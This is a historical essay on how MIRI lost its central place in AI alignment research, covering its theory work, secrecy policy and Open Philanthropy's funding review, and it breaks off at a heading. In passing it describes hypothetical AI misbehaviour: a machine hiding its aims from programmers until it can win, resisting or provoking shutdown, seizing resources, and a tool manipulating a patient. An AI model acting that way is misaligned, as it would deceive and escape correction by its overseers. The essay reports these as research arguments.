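# How MIRI lost its central place in AI alignment research, and who gained influence

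## What MIRI was and what its authority consisted of

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger of losing control of advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. For much of the next fifteen years, people who worried about that danger took their problems, vocabulary and many of their expectations from MIRI. From about 2016 they increasingly looked instead to Open Philanthropy (a large funder, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), newer research groups, universities, and safety teams at AI companies.

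The central problem, which researchers call alignment, is making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. People who discuss MIRI's place in alignment research often conflate whether it lost influence, why it did, and whether its claims were right. These are separate questions, since an organisation can lose influence and still be right.

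### From speeding up AI to fearing it

The founders called their organisation the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, after the "singularity", a supposed moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI said its original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and MIRI dates its turn to alignment to around 2003.

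The change was less sudden than this suggests. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's stated purpose from 2000 was already to create a "Friendly" self-improving AI, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features that would make such a mind benevolent. But Yudkowsky then thought of friendliness as a precaution. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traced his change of mind to a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forces a particular outcome without any thinking. He saw that this effect, natural selection and human intelligence all squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimisation process, and realised that it could steer towards any outcome at all. Looking back at an AI design he had sketched in 1997, he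 concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and left behind computers with no programs to run.

MIRI spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building a community. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and raised money from the technology investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a series of essays on reasoning, evidence and AI, first on Overcoming Bias, a blog started by the economist Robin Hanson, and from February 2009 on his own site, LessWrong. In 2010 he began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction meant to teach the same lessons. The institute sold the conference at the end of 2012. In January 2013 it took its present name and turned to agent foundations, its term for mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent would work.

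### The core claims

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, set out the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A machine could have all of that and care only about the number of paperclips in existence. He argued that the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts, because a superb planner might lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. But the thesis shows only what is possible, not how likely engineers are to build a machine with harmful goals. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) objected on this point. He thought that AIs being "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since the same is true of every creature, including humans.

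Most goals give an agent a reason to survive, to keep the same goal, and to control more matter and energy, because each makes it more likely to get what it wants. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom named it instrumental convergence. A machine could therefore be dangerous without being hostile because, in the words of MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), "you are made of atoms it can use for something else." In the list of claims that Caplan answered, Yudkowsky added that such a machine would persuade its programmers that it was friendly and show no sign of disagreement until it was nearly certain of winning. Caplan agreed with this claim. Others doubted the assumption that an agent pursues its goals consistently. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay objected that plenty of minds, including his own, do not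 work like that. Yudkowsky replied that he did not think humans did either, but that the insight still stood.

Takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, may be fast. This idea is older than MIRI. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues credited it to I. J. Good in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Good proposed in 1965 that machines smart enough to improve themselves would then spot further improvements, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". MIRI argued that a sufficiently smart AI could quickly increase its intelligence in ways that made further increases possible, such as rewriting its own algorithms or buying or stealing computing time, and that it would reach very high levels of intelligence before it ran out of ways to improve. The end point is superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at essentially every mental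 task.

This claim drew the most sustained opposition. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it online in late 2008, with Hanson expecting slower growth spread over many competing projects. A reader of Yudkowsky raised a simpler objection in *What I Think, If Not Why*: an AI may be able to improve only some parts of itself, and the process may stop once it has improved them. Caplan thought Hanson had won. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his own position had not settled a question on which everything depends, which is how much extra intelligence each round of improvement yields. He listed it among the open questions in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

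MIRI argued that the first attempt at powerful AI must succeed. Engineers normally build something, watch it fail and try again, but if an AI gains power quickly and has reason to hide its aims, its makers may not get another try. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky compared the situation to ground that may conceal a landmine, and wrote that the only rule that would have saved his younger self was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." On this view, getting an AI's goals almost right would still be a failure. MIRI compared this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect the caller to somebody who is 90% similar to Yudkowsky. An AI told only to make people happy might turn their pleasure centres up to maximum. MIRI concluded that basic research had to start early, and that a careful project would need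 a lead over careless ones.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, disputed the strategy in the comments under the essay. He thought that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a small group that insisted on solving it first would lose the race and change nothing. In his view, the group would do better to make the first powerful system as safe as it could. Yudkowsky answered that safety could not be a separate module, because doing the right thing "is the AI". Although they agreed about the danger, they disagreed about whether partial safety was worth having, and that disagreement continued for many years after the exchange.

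### Deep learning and language models

MIRI formulated these claims before deep learning came to dominate AI research. In 2008, Yudkowsky described an AI as having a model that links possible actions to outcomes and a utility function, supplied by a designer, that scores those outcomes. Deep learning instead trains a neural network, which is a huge set of adjustable numbers, or weights, arranged in successive layers that turn an input into an output. Engineers repeatedly run examples through the network, measure its error, and change the weights slightly to reduce it. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks trained this way to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous amount of text.

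Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Nobody writes the finished system's goals in code. How far MIRI's arguments apply to such systems became one of the main disagreements among alignment researchers.

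### What kind of authority MIRI had around 2012

Intellectual authority is the power to set the problems others work on, have one's judgments of research accepted, have one's forecasts adopted, and recruit or inspire people. Somebody can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a student may enter a field because of an essay and later reject its argument. Much of this authority rests on deference, which means adopting a conclusion because of who holds it, without having checked the argument.

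MIRI had little competition. The overview of 2000 to 2012 in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names only two other organisations, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which opened in 2005. The field was still tiny in 2016. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, put that year's funding at about $6.6 million, with the largest share going to MIRI.

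The Oxford institute was the closest thing MIRI had to a rival. It had the academic standing that MIRI lacked, and it also studied other threats to humanity, but on AI the two were closer to partners. Bostrom introduced the paperclip example in a 2003 paper. He quoted Yudkowsky at length in 2012 and cited him on the problem of giving an AI the right values, while MIRI referred its readers to Bostrom for the orthogonality thesis. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made much the same case to a far larger public.

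So MIRI and Bostrom together set the problems for the few people who worked on them. MIRI's 2013 list of theses suggests how few there were, since it cited eight authors in all, six of whom worked at MIRI or the Oxford institute. Outside this group, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI in the 2009 edition of their standard AI textbook, according to Timelines Wiki, but computer science departments had no research programme on these problems.

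MIRI's judgments of research carried some weight on LessWrong but very little in universities. In a comment on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a history of the subject by MIRI's then director, Muehlhauser, one reader joked that the summary had cut their "hero worship" of Yudkowsky by 20% to 40%. One joke is weak evidence of deference, but the reader evidently expected others to recognise the attitude. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the news site Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that until quite recently most of his colleagues wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Yudkowsky had never attended college, which probably did not help MIRI's standing with academics. Even a sympathetic outsider, the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky (2012), found serious faults in the institute's arguments and management in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute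 (SI)*, and its director conceded some of them.

MIRI committed itself to very little about when human-level AI would arrive. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote only that humans "may" create it this century. The best-known date of the period, 2045, came from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. When Yudkowsky replied to Caplan in 2016, he said that he did not know the year and that nobody else did either. Imagining that a gunman forced him to answer, he inferred from his plans that he was working to a horizon of 8 to 40 years. He was much firmer about what would come next. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if life were still going on as usual two years after an AI could pass an unrestricted one-hour Turing test, in which a judge is free to probe any human ability that conversation can reveal. MIRI's distinctive forecast was about speed and consequences, and critics such as Hanson and Caplan could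 study the argument closely without adopting it.

MIRI was strongest at recruiting, which is also where the evidence is best. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, were formative in their decision to join the field. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has described getting "sucked in" by the story and later giving his younger brother a custom-printed set. Many participants in MIRI's visiting fellowship first came across the institute on LessWrong, and at least four of its major donors in 2013 first encountered it through the fan fiction.

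Testimony like this comes from people who joined and stayed. A survey that Open Philanthropy ran in late 2020 has the same weakness, but it covers 217 respondents, most of them involved in or interested in work to protect humanity's long-term future. Eli Rose reported in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Yudkowsky's works were among the seven influences that came out strongest on several measures, along with Bostrom's works and the Oxford institute. Respondents also complained more often about organisations and writings from the circle around LessWrong than about others. Rose thought that most of the effects dated from 2015 to 2018, so the survey shows that the writings remained influential but is weaker evidence of how influential they were in 2012. MIRI itself was not among the seven or in the "second tier" that Rose named, which included LessWrong. Its omission may mean little because Rose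 withheld the full ranking, but it fits the recruits' own accounts of being influenced by reading Yudkowsky.

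## MIRI's own research, 2013 to 2020

After changing its name in 2013, MIRI put most of its effort into technical research. Its researchers first published theorems about idealised reasoners, work they called agent foundations. In 2017 they also started trying to invent a replacement for the training methods behind deep learning, and they kept nearly all of that work private.

### Why theory had to come first

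Soares and Fallenstein set out the agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They wanted a superintelligence that would reliably pursue whatever goals its makers gave it and help them correct their mistakes, and they wanted those goals to be good. Most of the agenda concerned reliability, because they thought it offered the most problems that researchers could already work on.

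They did not think testing could show that such a system was safe. In one experiment they cited, an evolutionary search program was supposed to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Instead, it turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that trick in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. A superintelligence would presumably find much stranger shortcuts, so its makers would need to know why it would behave well in situations they had never imagined.

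Soares and Fallenstein used chess as their model for such knowledge. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because a chess position does not determine the next move the way one step of a calculation determines the next. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out every possible continuation as a branching tree and work backwards from the endings. No computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer who knows the ideal can explain why a practical shortcut ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of understanding for general intelligence. They conceded that engineers have often built things that worked before anyone had a theory of them, but thought this too dangerous where mistakes could cost lives.

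MIRI's researchers thought that even an adequate theory of an ideal agent was missing. The standard mathematical models put the agent outside its world, receiving observations and sending back actions. A real machine is part of the world and smaller than it, and the world may contain copies of it. Suppose two identical programs play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Standard causal reasoning treats the other player's choice as fixed and recommends betrayal, even though two identical programs will make the same choice. MIRI later grouped such problems under the name "embedded agency".

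### Löb's theorem and the trustworthy successor

MIRI expected people to build a machine that would then improve itself or design a better one, so a great deal would depend on how well the first machine judged its successors. Fallenstein and Soares made this a separate topic in *Vingean Reflection*. They named it after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who stressed how hard it is for people to predict anything smarter than they are. If a machine could work out in advance everything its successor would do, the successor would not be any smarter, so the machine needs general reasons to trust it.

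MIRI studied the problem in formal logic, since engineers use formal proof where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. Imagine a parent machine that takes an action only after it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but finds proofs faster. The parent would like to argue as follows:

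1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved from T that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The parent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's program. It cannot prove line 2 in general, even though it relies on T for everything it does. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that, for any statement φ, a system like T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it can prove φ itself. The parent can therefore prove line 2 for a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe, so it must still check actions one at a time. Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency is the special case where φ is 0 = 1.

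Adding line 2 to the axioms gives a stronger system, T₁. A parent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T, but not one that reasons in T₁, so each generation would need weaker axioms than the one before. By Löb's theorem, a system with an axiom stating that everything it proves is true would prove every statement, including false ones. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013.

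Löb's theorem also had a constructive use. In 2014 Bárász and colleagues studied programs that read each other's source code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. By Löb's theorem, two such programs both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. A program that always betrays cannot take advantage of them.

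Soares (2018) reported in *2018 Update*, a long statement of MIRI's research plans, that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the obstacle. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Oxford institute, had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities, although some related difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics. Positive results along Armstrong's lines came only in 2025, when Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched some in *Understanding Trust*. They proved that an agent which chooses its whole plan of action at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that only its outward behaviour affects how well it does. They found this unsatisfying, since such an agent has no later self to trust. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, they had to assume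 that its separate choices would fit together well. They wrote that such theorems "have a long way to go" before they yield significant practical advice.

A neural network can act without first proving anything, so Löb's theorem doesn't directly limit it. The question that still applies is whether a model that could alter its own weights would leave its safeguards in place, but the theorems provide no way to test or train for this. Even some sympathetic readers doubted that the obstacle deserved so much attention. One commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with this line of work, accepted that the obstacle mattered for an AI that rewrites itself all the way to superintelligence, but preferred to assume that the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed, which might make useful guarantees easier to get.

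Corrigibility is the related problem of designing a machine that lets people correct it. This is difficult because instrumental convergence gives an agent a reason to protect its current goals. MIRI reduced the problem to a toy case called the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, without leading it to prevent or cause the press. An agent that values finishing its task more than being off has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, while one that values being off more has a reason to get somebody to press it. Soares and Fallenstein expected penalties for deception to fail because a clever agent would find manipulations that the definition didn't cover, and they acknowledged that nobody had a satisfactory formal account. This work gives somebody training a neural network a precise description of a behaviour to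 look for and a reason to expect it, but no way to prevent it.

### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known theorem concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Probability theory handles uncertainty about the world, such as how a coin landed, but it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Someone may know exactly how to compute π without knowing whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as likely as anything that implies it, so if arithmetic implies that the digit is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Real machines have limited time to compute, and MIRI wanted to know what good guesses would look like under that limit.

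*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts prices and must buy or sell at them, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. The traders are programs that place orders based on the prices so far. Only efficient traders count, meaning those whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

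Suppose the reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day, and the prover proves the sentence on day 10. Before then, the trader could have lost at most $4.50. Afterwards each share is worth a dollar, so the trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and $50 ahead on day 100, and its profit keeps growing without limit. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited, counting every combination of truth values that the proofs so far have not ruled out. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

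The rule also corrects inconsistent prices on sentences that nobody will ever prove. For example, a trader might buy ten shares each of sentence A at 20 cents and sentence B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. If the prover then shows that at least one of the sentences is true, without showing which, the trader's shares are worth at least $10, a sure profit of at least $5. A trader that could keep buying at those prices would exploit the market, so the prices of A and B must rise until, in the long run, they add up to at least a dollar.

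Self-referential sentences could have made the scheme fail. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Everyone should then buy the share at any price below 50 cents, because it pays out, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it is worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues solved this by requiring each trader's orders to change with the price without sudden jumps. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then place no order at some price in between, which the reasoner can find. They built a logical inductor by combining all the efficient traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and setting prices so that it could not profit.

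Many properties follow from the ban on exploitation. If nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, a logical inductor eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given one is a 7. It can also become confident that a claim is true before the theorem prover proves it. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the only way to prove this for a particular input is to run it, which takes longer for each new input. A logical inductor eventually becomes nearly certain that each new output will be 0, 1 or 2, long before the run finishes. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, a kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a reasoner that works purely by proof. The algorithm met twelve of the seventeen standards for good mathematical guessing that the researchers had collected from earlier literature, although they had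 designed it to meet only two.

They also called it "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing time, it does not choose what to think about, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Changing a reasoner's prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether it is a logical inductor, so no finite test could show whether a neural network meets the standard. In a shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) admitted that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", which is awkward in a model of reasoning that people are supposed to understand.

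Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to. He valued it because it was a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody had been able to write down, even in principle, a few years earlier. He called this kind of progress "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which had confused him at ten, as it had the best mathematicians of 1700, but no longer did by twenty, because later mathematicians had supplied better concepts. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that without the idea of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". Soares admitted that most people in the field looked at MIRI oddly when it got excited about such results. The theorems could win over people who already thought alignment needed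 deconfusion, but they gave others little reason to think it did.

### The 2017 programme and its secrecy

By 2017 MIRI had more money and was worried by the pace of machine learning. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) announced new research directions alongside agent foundations. The new projects relied much more on programming, and MIRI recruited Edward Kmett, a well-known developer who worked in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians. It aimed to hire ten more researchers over the next two years.

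MIRI's most ambitious project was to find another basis for powerful AI. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small corrections to the network's weights. Soares compared this to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people with other aims, who now use birth control. He feared that gradient descent would likewise produce a capable system whose internal aims differed from those it was trained for. He also thought that a system built on anything like current principles would be too opaque to align in practice, however much researchers improved its robustness. MIRI therefore looked for methods that were as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. It did not expect them to compete on speed or cost, and Soares guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use for the work. Meanwhile, Paul Christiano and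 others were developing prosaic alignment, which takes existing machine-learning methods as given.

Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. One worry was that a better understanding of how to aim an AI might also help people build more powerful ones. Nobody could tell in advance whether MIRI's insights would have this effect, and Soares illustrated the uncertainty with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a calculation but doesn't speed it up, so publishing something similar would be harmless. Probability theory looked just as harmless at first, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning.

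His other reasons were about getting work done. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas that might be risky to publish, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, and he doubted that outsiders gained much from hearing them.

He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, collaborate, get useful criticism and raise money, since donors would have less to judge. A reader who was planning a dissertation on a related subject complained of the risk of duplicating MIRI's private work. Another pointed out that MIRI's future recruits were probably teaching themselves from its published papers. Others thought the policy was sensible for a group that cared only about making progress, but bad for building a field.

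Soares wrote that MIRI was not trying to influence machine learning, persuade anyone or build a field, because plenty of other people were already doing that. Some of MIRI's later loss of influence was therefore a consequence it had accepted. Because the programme was private, other researchers could not take up its problems or check its proofs, and anyone who believed in it had to rely on the judgment of the people running it.

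In 2018 nobody at MIRI had expected the new research to end soon. A year later MIRI still spoke of steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. In December 2020 it announced that the search for alternatives to gradient descent had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work (MIRI, 2020). Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. The work had also moved too slowly for the time they thought remained. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others looked for new ideas. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, exceeding the roughly $6.8 million it had expected to spend largely because of the pandemic.

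Outsiders could not settle Soares's question either, because they had not seen the work. MIRI's research leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about their rivals' approaches even after the failure. Some public research had continued throughout. Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider. MIRI warned that its published work did not represent its research as a whole.

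### Did MIRI mean to build a powerful AI?

Wei Dai, who devised a decision theory that MIRI's researchers built on, has long argued that MIRI's strategy was reckless. He says MIRI planned for a small team, perhaps with a single philosopher, to build a self-improving Friendly AI that would transform the world. He made this criticism in reply to a history of the field by Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had praised the clarity of the early LessWrong community. Dai wrote that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding MIRI's attempt to build such an AI.

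Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still held the plan in 2016. Dai pointed to MIRI's stated plan of around 2013 and said he could find no clear retraction until much later. He also cited Jessica Taylor, a co-inventor of logical induction who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. Dai said she told him after 2016 that MIRI had been looking for recruits for a determined attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

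The documents support Dai's account of the earlier years. In a 2011 video, Yudkowsky summed up the institute's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." But the 2013 bylaws allowed MIRI to build a smarter-than-human AI only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser, the director, hoped this would never be necessary. The evidence for 2016 is weaker because it consists of Dai's memory of what Taylor told him and the absence of a retraction.

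MIRI also changed the kind of AI it had in mind. Early on, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and then act on that indefinitely. By about 2016 MIRI had largely turned to a more limited machine that would carry out one decisive task, such as stopping anyone from building a dangerous AI. Its 2017 strategy was for a sufficiently careful project, not necessarily MIRI, to build a "minimal aligned AGI" of this sort.

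Ngo's main reply was that the plan would have failed safely, because its first step was to solve agent foundations and a team that never managed that would never reach the dangerous part. This fits what happened in 2020, when MIRI's leaders gave up on their main project and said so. But Dai worried about a team that wrongly believes it has succeeded. He compared MIRI's plan with cryptography, where many experts attack a proposed standard in public for years before anybody relies on it. A group working quickly and in secret could not have received that scrutiny.

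### The case for agent foundations, and the doubts

Ngo also defended the research itself. He argued that hardly anyone before Newton would have guessed that such simple laws govern motion, and that the same was true of evolution before Darwin and computation before Turing. A subject may look hopelessly messy only because nobody understands it yet. Very few people have looked for a comparable theory of intelligence, so their lack of success so far is weak evidence that none exists. His critics answered that intelligence may be too complicated for such a theory, and that any neat theory of it would depend on assumptions no real mind satisfies.

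Another objection is that a real science of intelligence would help people build powerful AI as well as control it. Soares had given this as a reason for secrecy. Ngo believes that the theory would do more for alignment than for capability, but acknowledged that he had not yet explained why in a way that would persuade sceptics.

Some of the people who doubted this research had contributed to it. One early contributor, credited with the main result in the paper on cooperating programs, saw little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems that companies are now building. The contributor still loved the subject as "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy", but left it to others to say whether it deserved money or prestige.

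## How Open Philanthropy judged and funded MIRI, 2012 to 2026

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky first heard of MIRI in 2007. In a 2010 blog post for GiveWell, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that MIRI was not a strong opportunity for donors.

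### The objections of 2012

Karnofsky's 2012 post explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He thought its plan was dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if its researchers designed a goal for a superintelligence and then switched the machine on, even after a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the safety argument. His reason was that the outcome would depend entirely on a complicated theory that nobody had tested by experiment.

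Karnofsky preferred what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to take it. An agent would calculate the best action in the same way and then carry it out. He argued that programmers can normally separate the calculation from the action, so they could build a very capable AI that only displayed its results. In his view, such an AI would have no motive to trick anyone and could help people work out how to build a safe agent. He complained that MIRI assumed advanced AI would be an agent. He also thought it more than 90% likely that MIRI's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or irrelevant.

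Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered that somebody would still have to turn "just make suggestions" into a program, however safe it sounds in English. A tool has to choose what to tell the user, so it needs a standard for a good answer. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and close, because it predicts that the patient will then despair and commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost. People would often be unable to check a tool's advice, such as a DNA sequence for a protein that supposedly cures cancer. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would take much the same specialists as building a safe agent. He added that plenty of software already acts without asking, such as programs that trade shares in microseconds.

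Karnofsky criticised the organisation as well as its arguments. It claimed unusual insight into rationality but had few achievements or expert endorsements, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, when its annual budget was about $541,000. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. Muehlhauser recalled there that when he became director he phoned its advisers, and most told him that nobody at the organisation had ever asked for their advice.

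### How Karnofsky changed his mind about the danger

Karnofsky had assumed that if experts did not support MIRI, they probably had strong arguments against it. He explained why he stopped believing this in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues mostly had no interest in MIRI's concerns but didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing them. He also expected the field to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but the book received a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that the alignment problem was real. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use anything like his own argument about tools.

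He had also learned more about the technology. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning made a program's workings very hard to inspect. By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about the problem more than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

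Open Philanthropy therefore came to accept much of MIRI's case that the danger from AI was real, and made AI risk one of its priorities. It still had to decide whether MIRI's mathematical research would reduce that risk.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work unusually hard to assess, so it organised a formal review. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, partly to see what an additional researcher might contribute. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older papers that might have involved Paul Christiano, who was by then one of its advisers. Four of the results concerned probabilities for mathematical statements, and one concerned machines that reason about their own proofs.

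The funder's four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisers and one or two outsiders reviewed each of the four papers. The outsiders were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the remaining result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran the funder's AI programme, reviewed it after a presentation, but no outsider did. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the advisers and grant-makers then met for a day to discuss their findings.

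The forms in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) show that the outsiders and the advisers answered different questions. The outsiders assessed originality, technical quality, clarity and what the results added to the theory of good reasoning. They also estimated how hard the results would be for someone else to reach, for instance whether a graduate student could reach them in a month. The advisers mainly assessed whether the work addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how promising it was compared with other safety research.

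The paper on machines that reason about their own proofs did best. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar extended a proof-checking system so it could reason about a copy of itself, which could reason about another copy, and so on to any chosen depth. The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could start such a project straight away. One adviser rated it about as promising as other safety proposals. Another found it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising than usual as safety research, because they expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb instead of proofs.

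*Inductive Coherence*, a forerunner of logical induction, did worse. It describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them with more computing time. One outsider objected that the method was extremely slow and gave no indication of how far to trust an early answer. An adviser pointed out that a system could meet the paper's standard and still be certain of something false when it had to act, as long as it eventually corrected the mistake. This adviser preferred research like a recent fix to Q-learning, a popular training method that tends to overestimate the value of actions. An outsider also found gaps in the main proof of another paper, on learning from delayed results, and Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

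Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally didn't think that solving the problems MIRI worked on was crucial for making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

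Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but it gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. There was general agreement that MIRI deserved some support for describing the alignment problem in detail when hardly anyone else was paying attention. MIRI had also brought other people into the field, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own verdict, since few people were qualified to judge the work and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic. But Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid of being associated with it.

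### MIRI's answer

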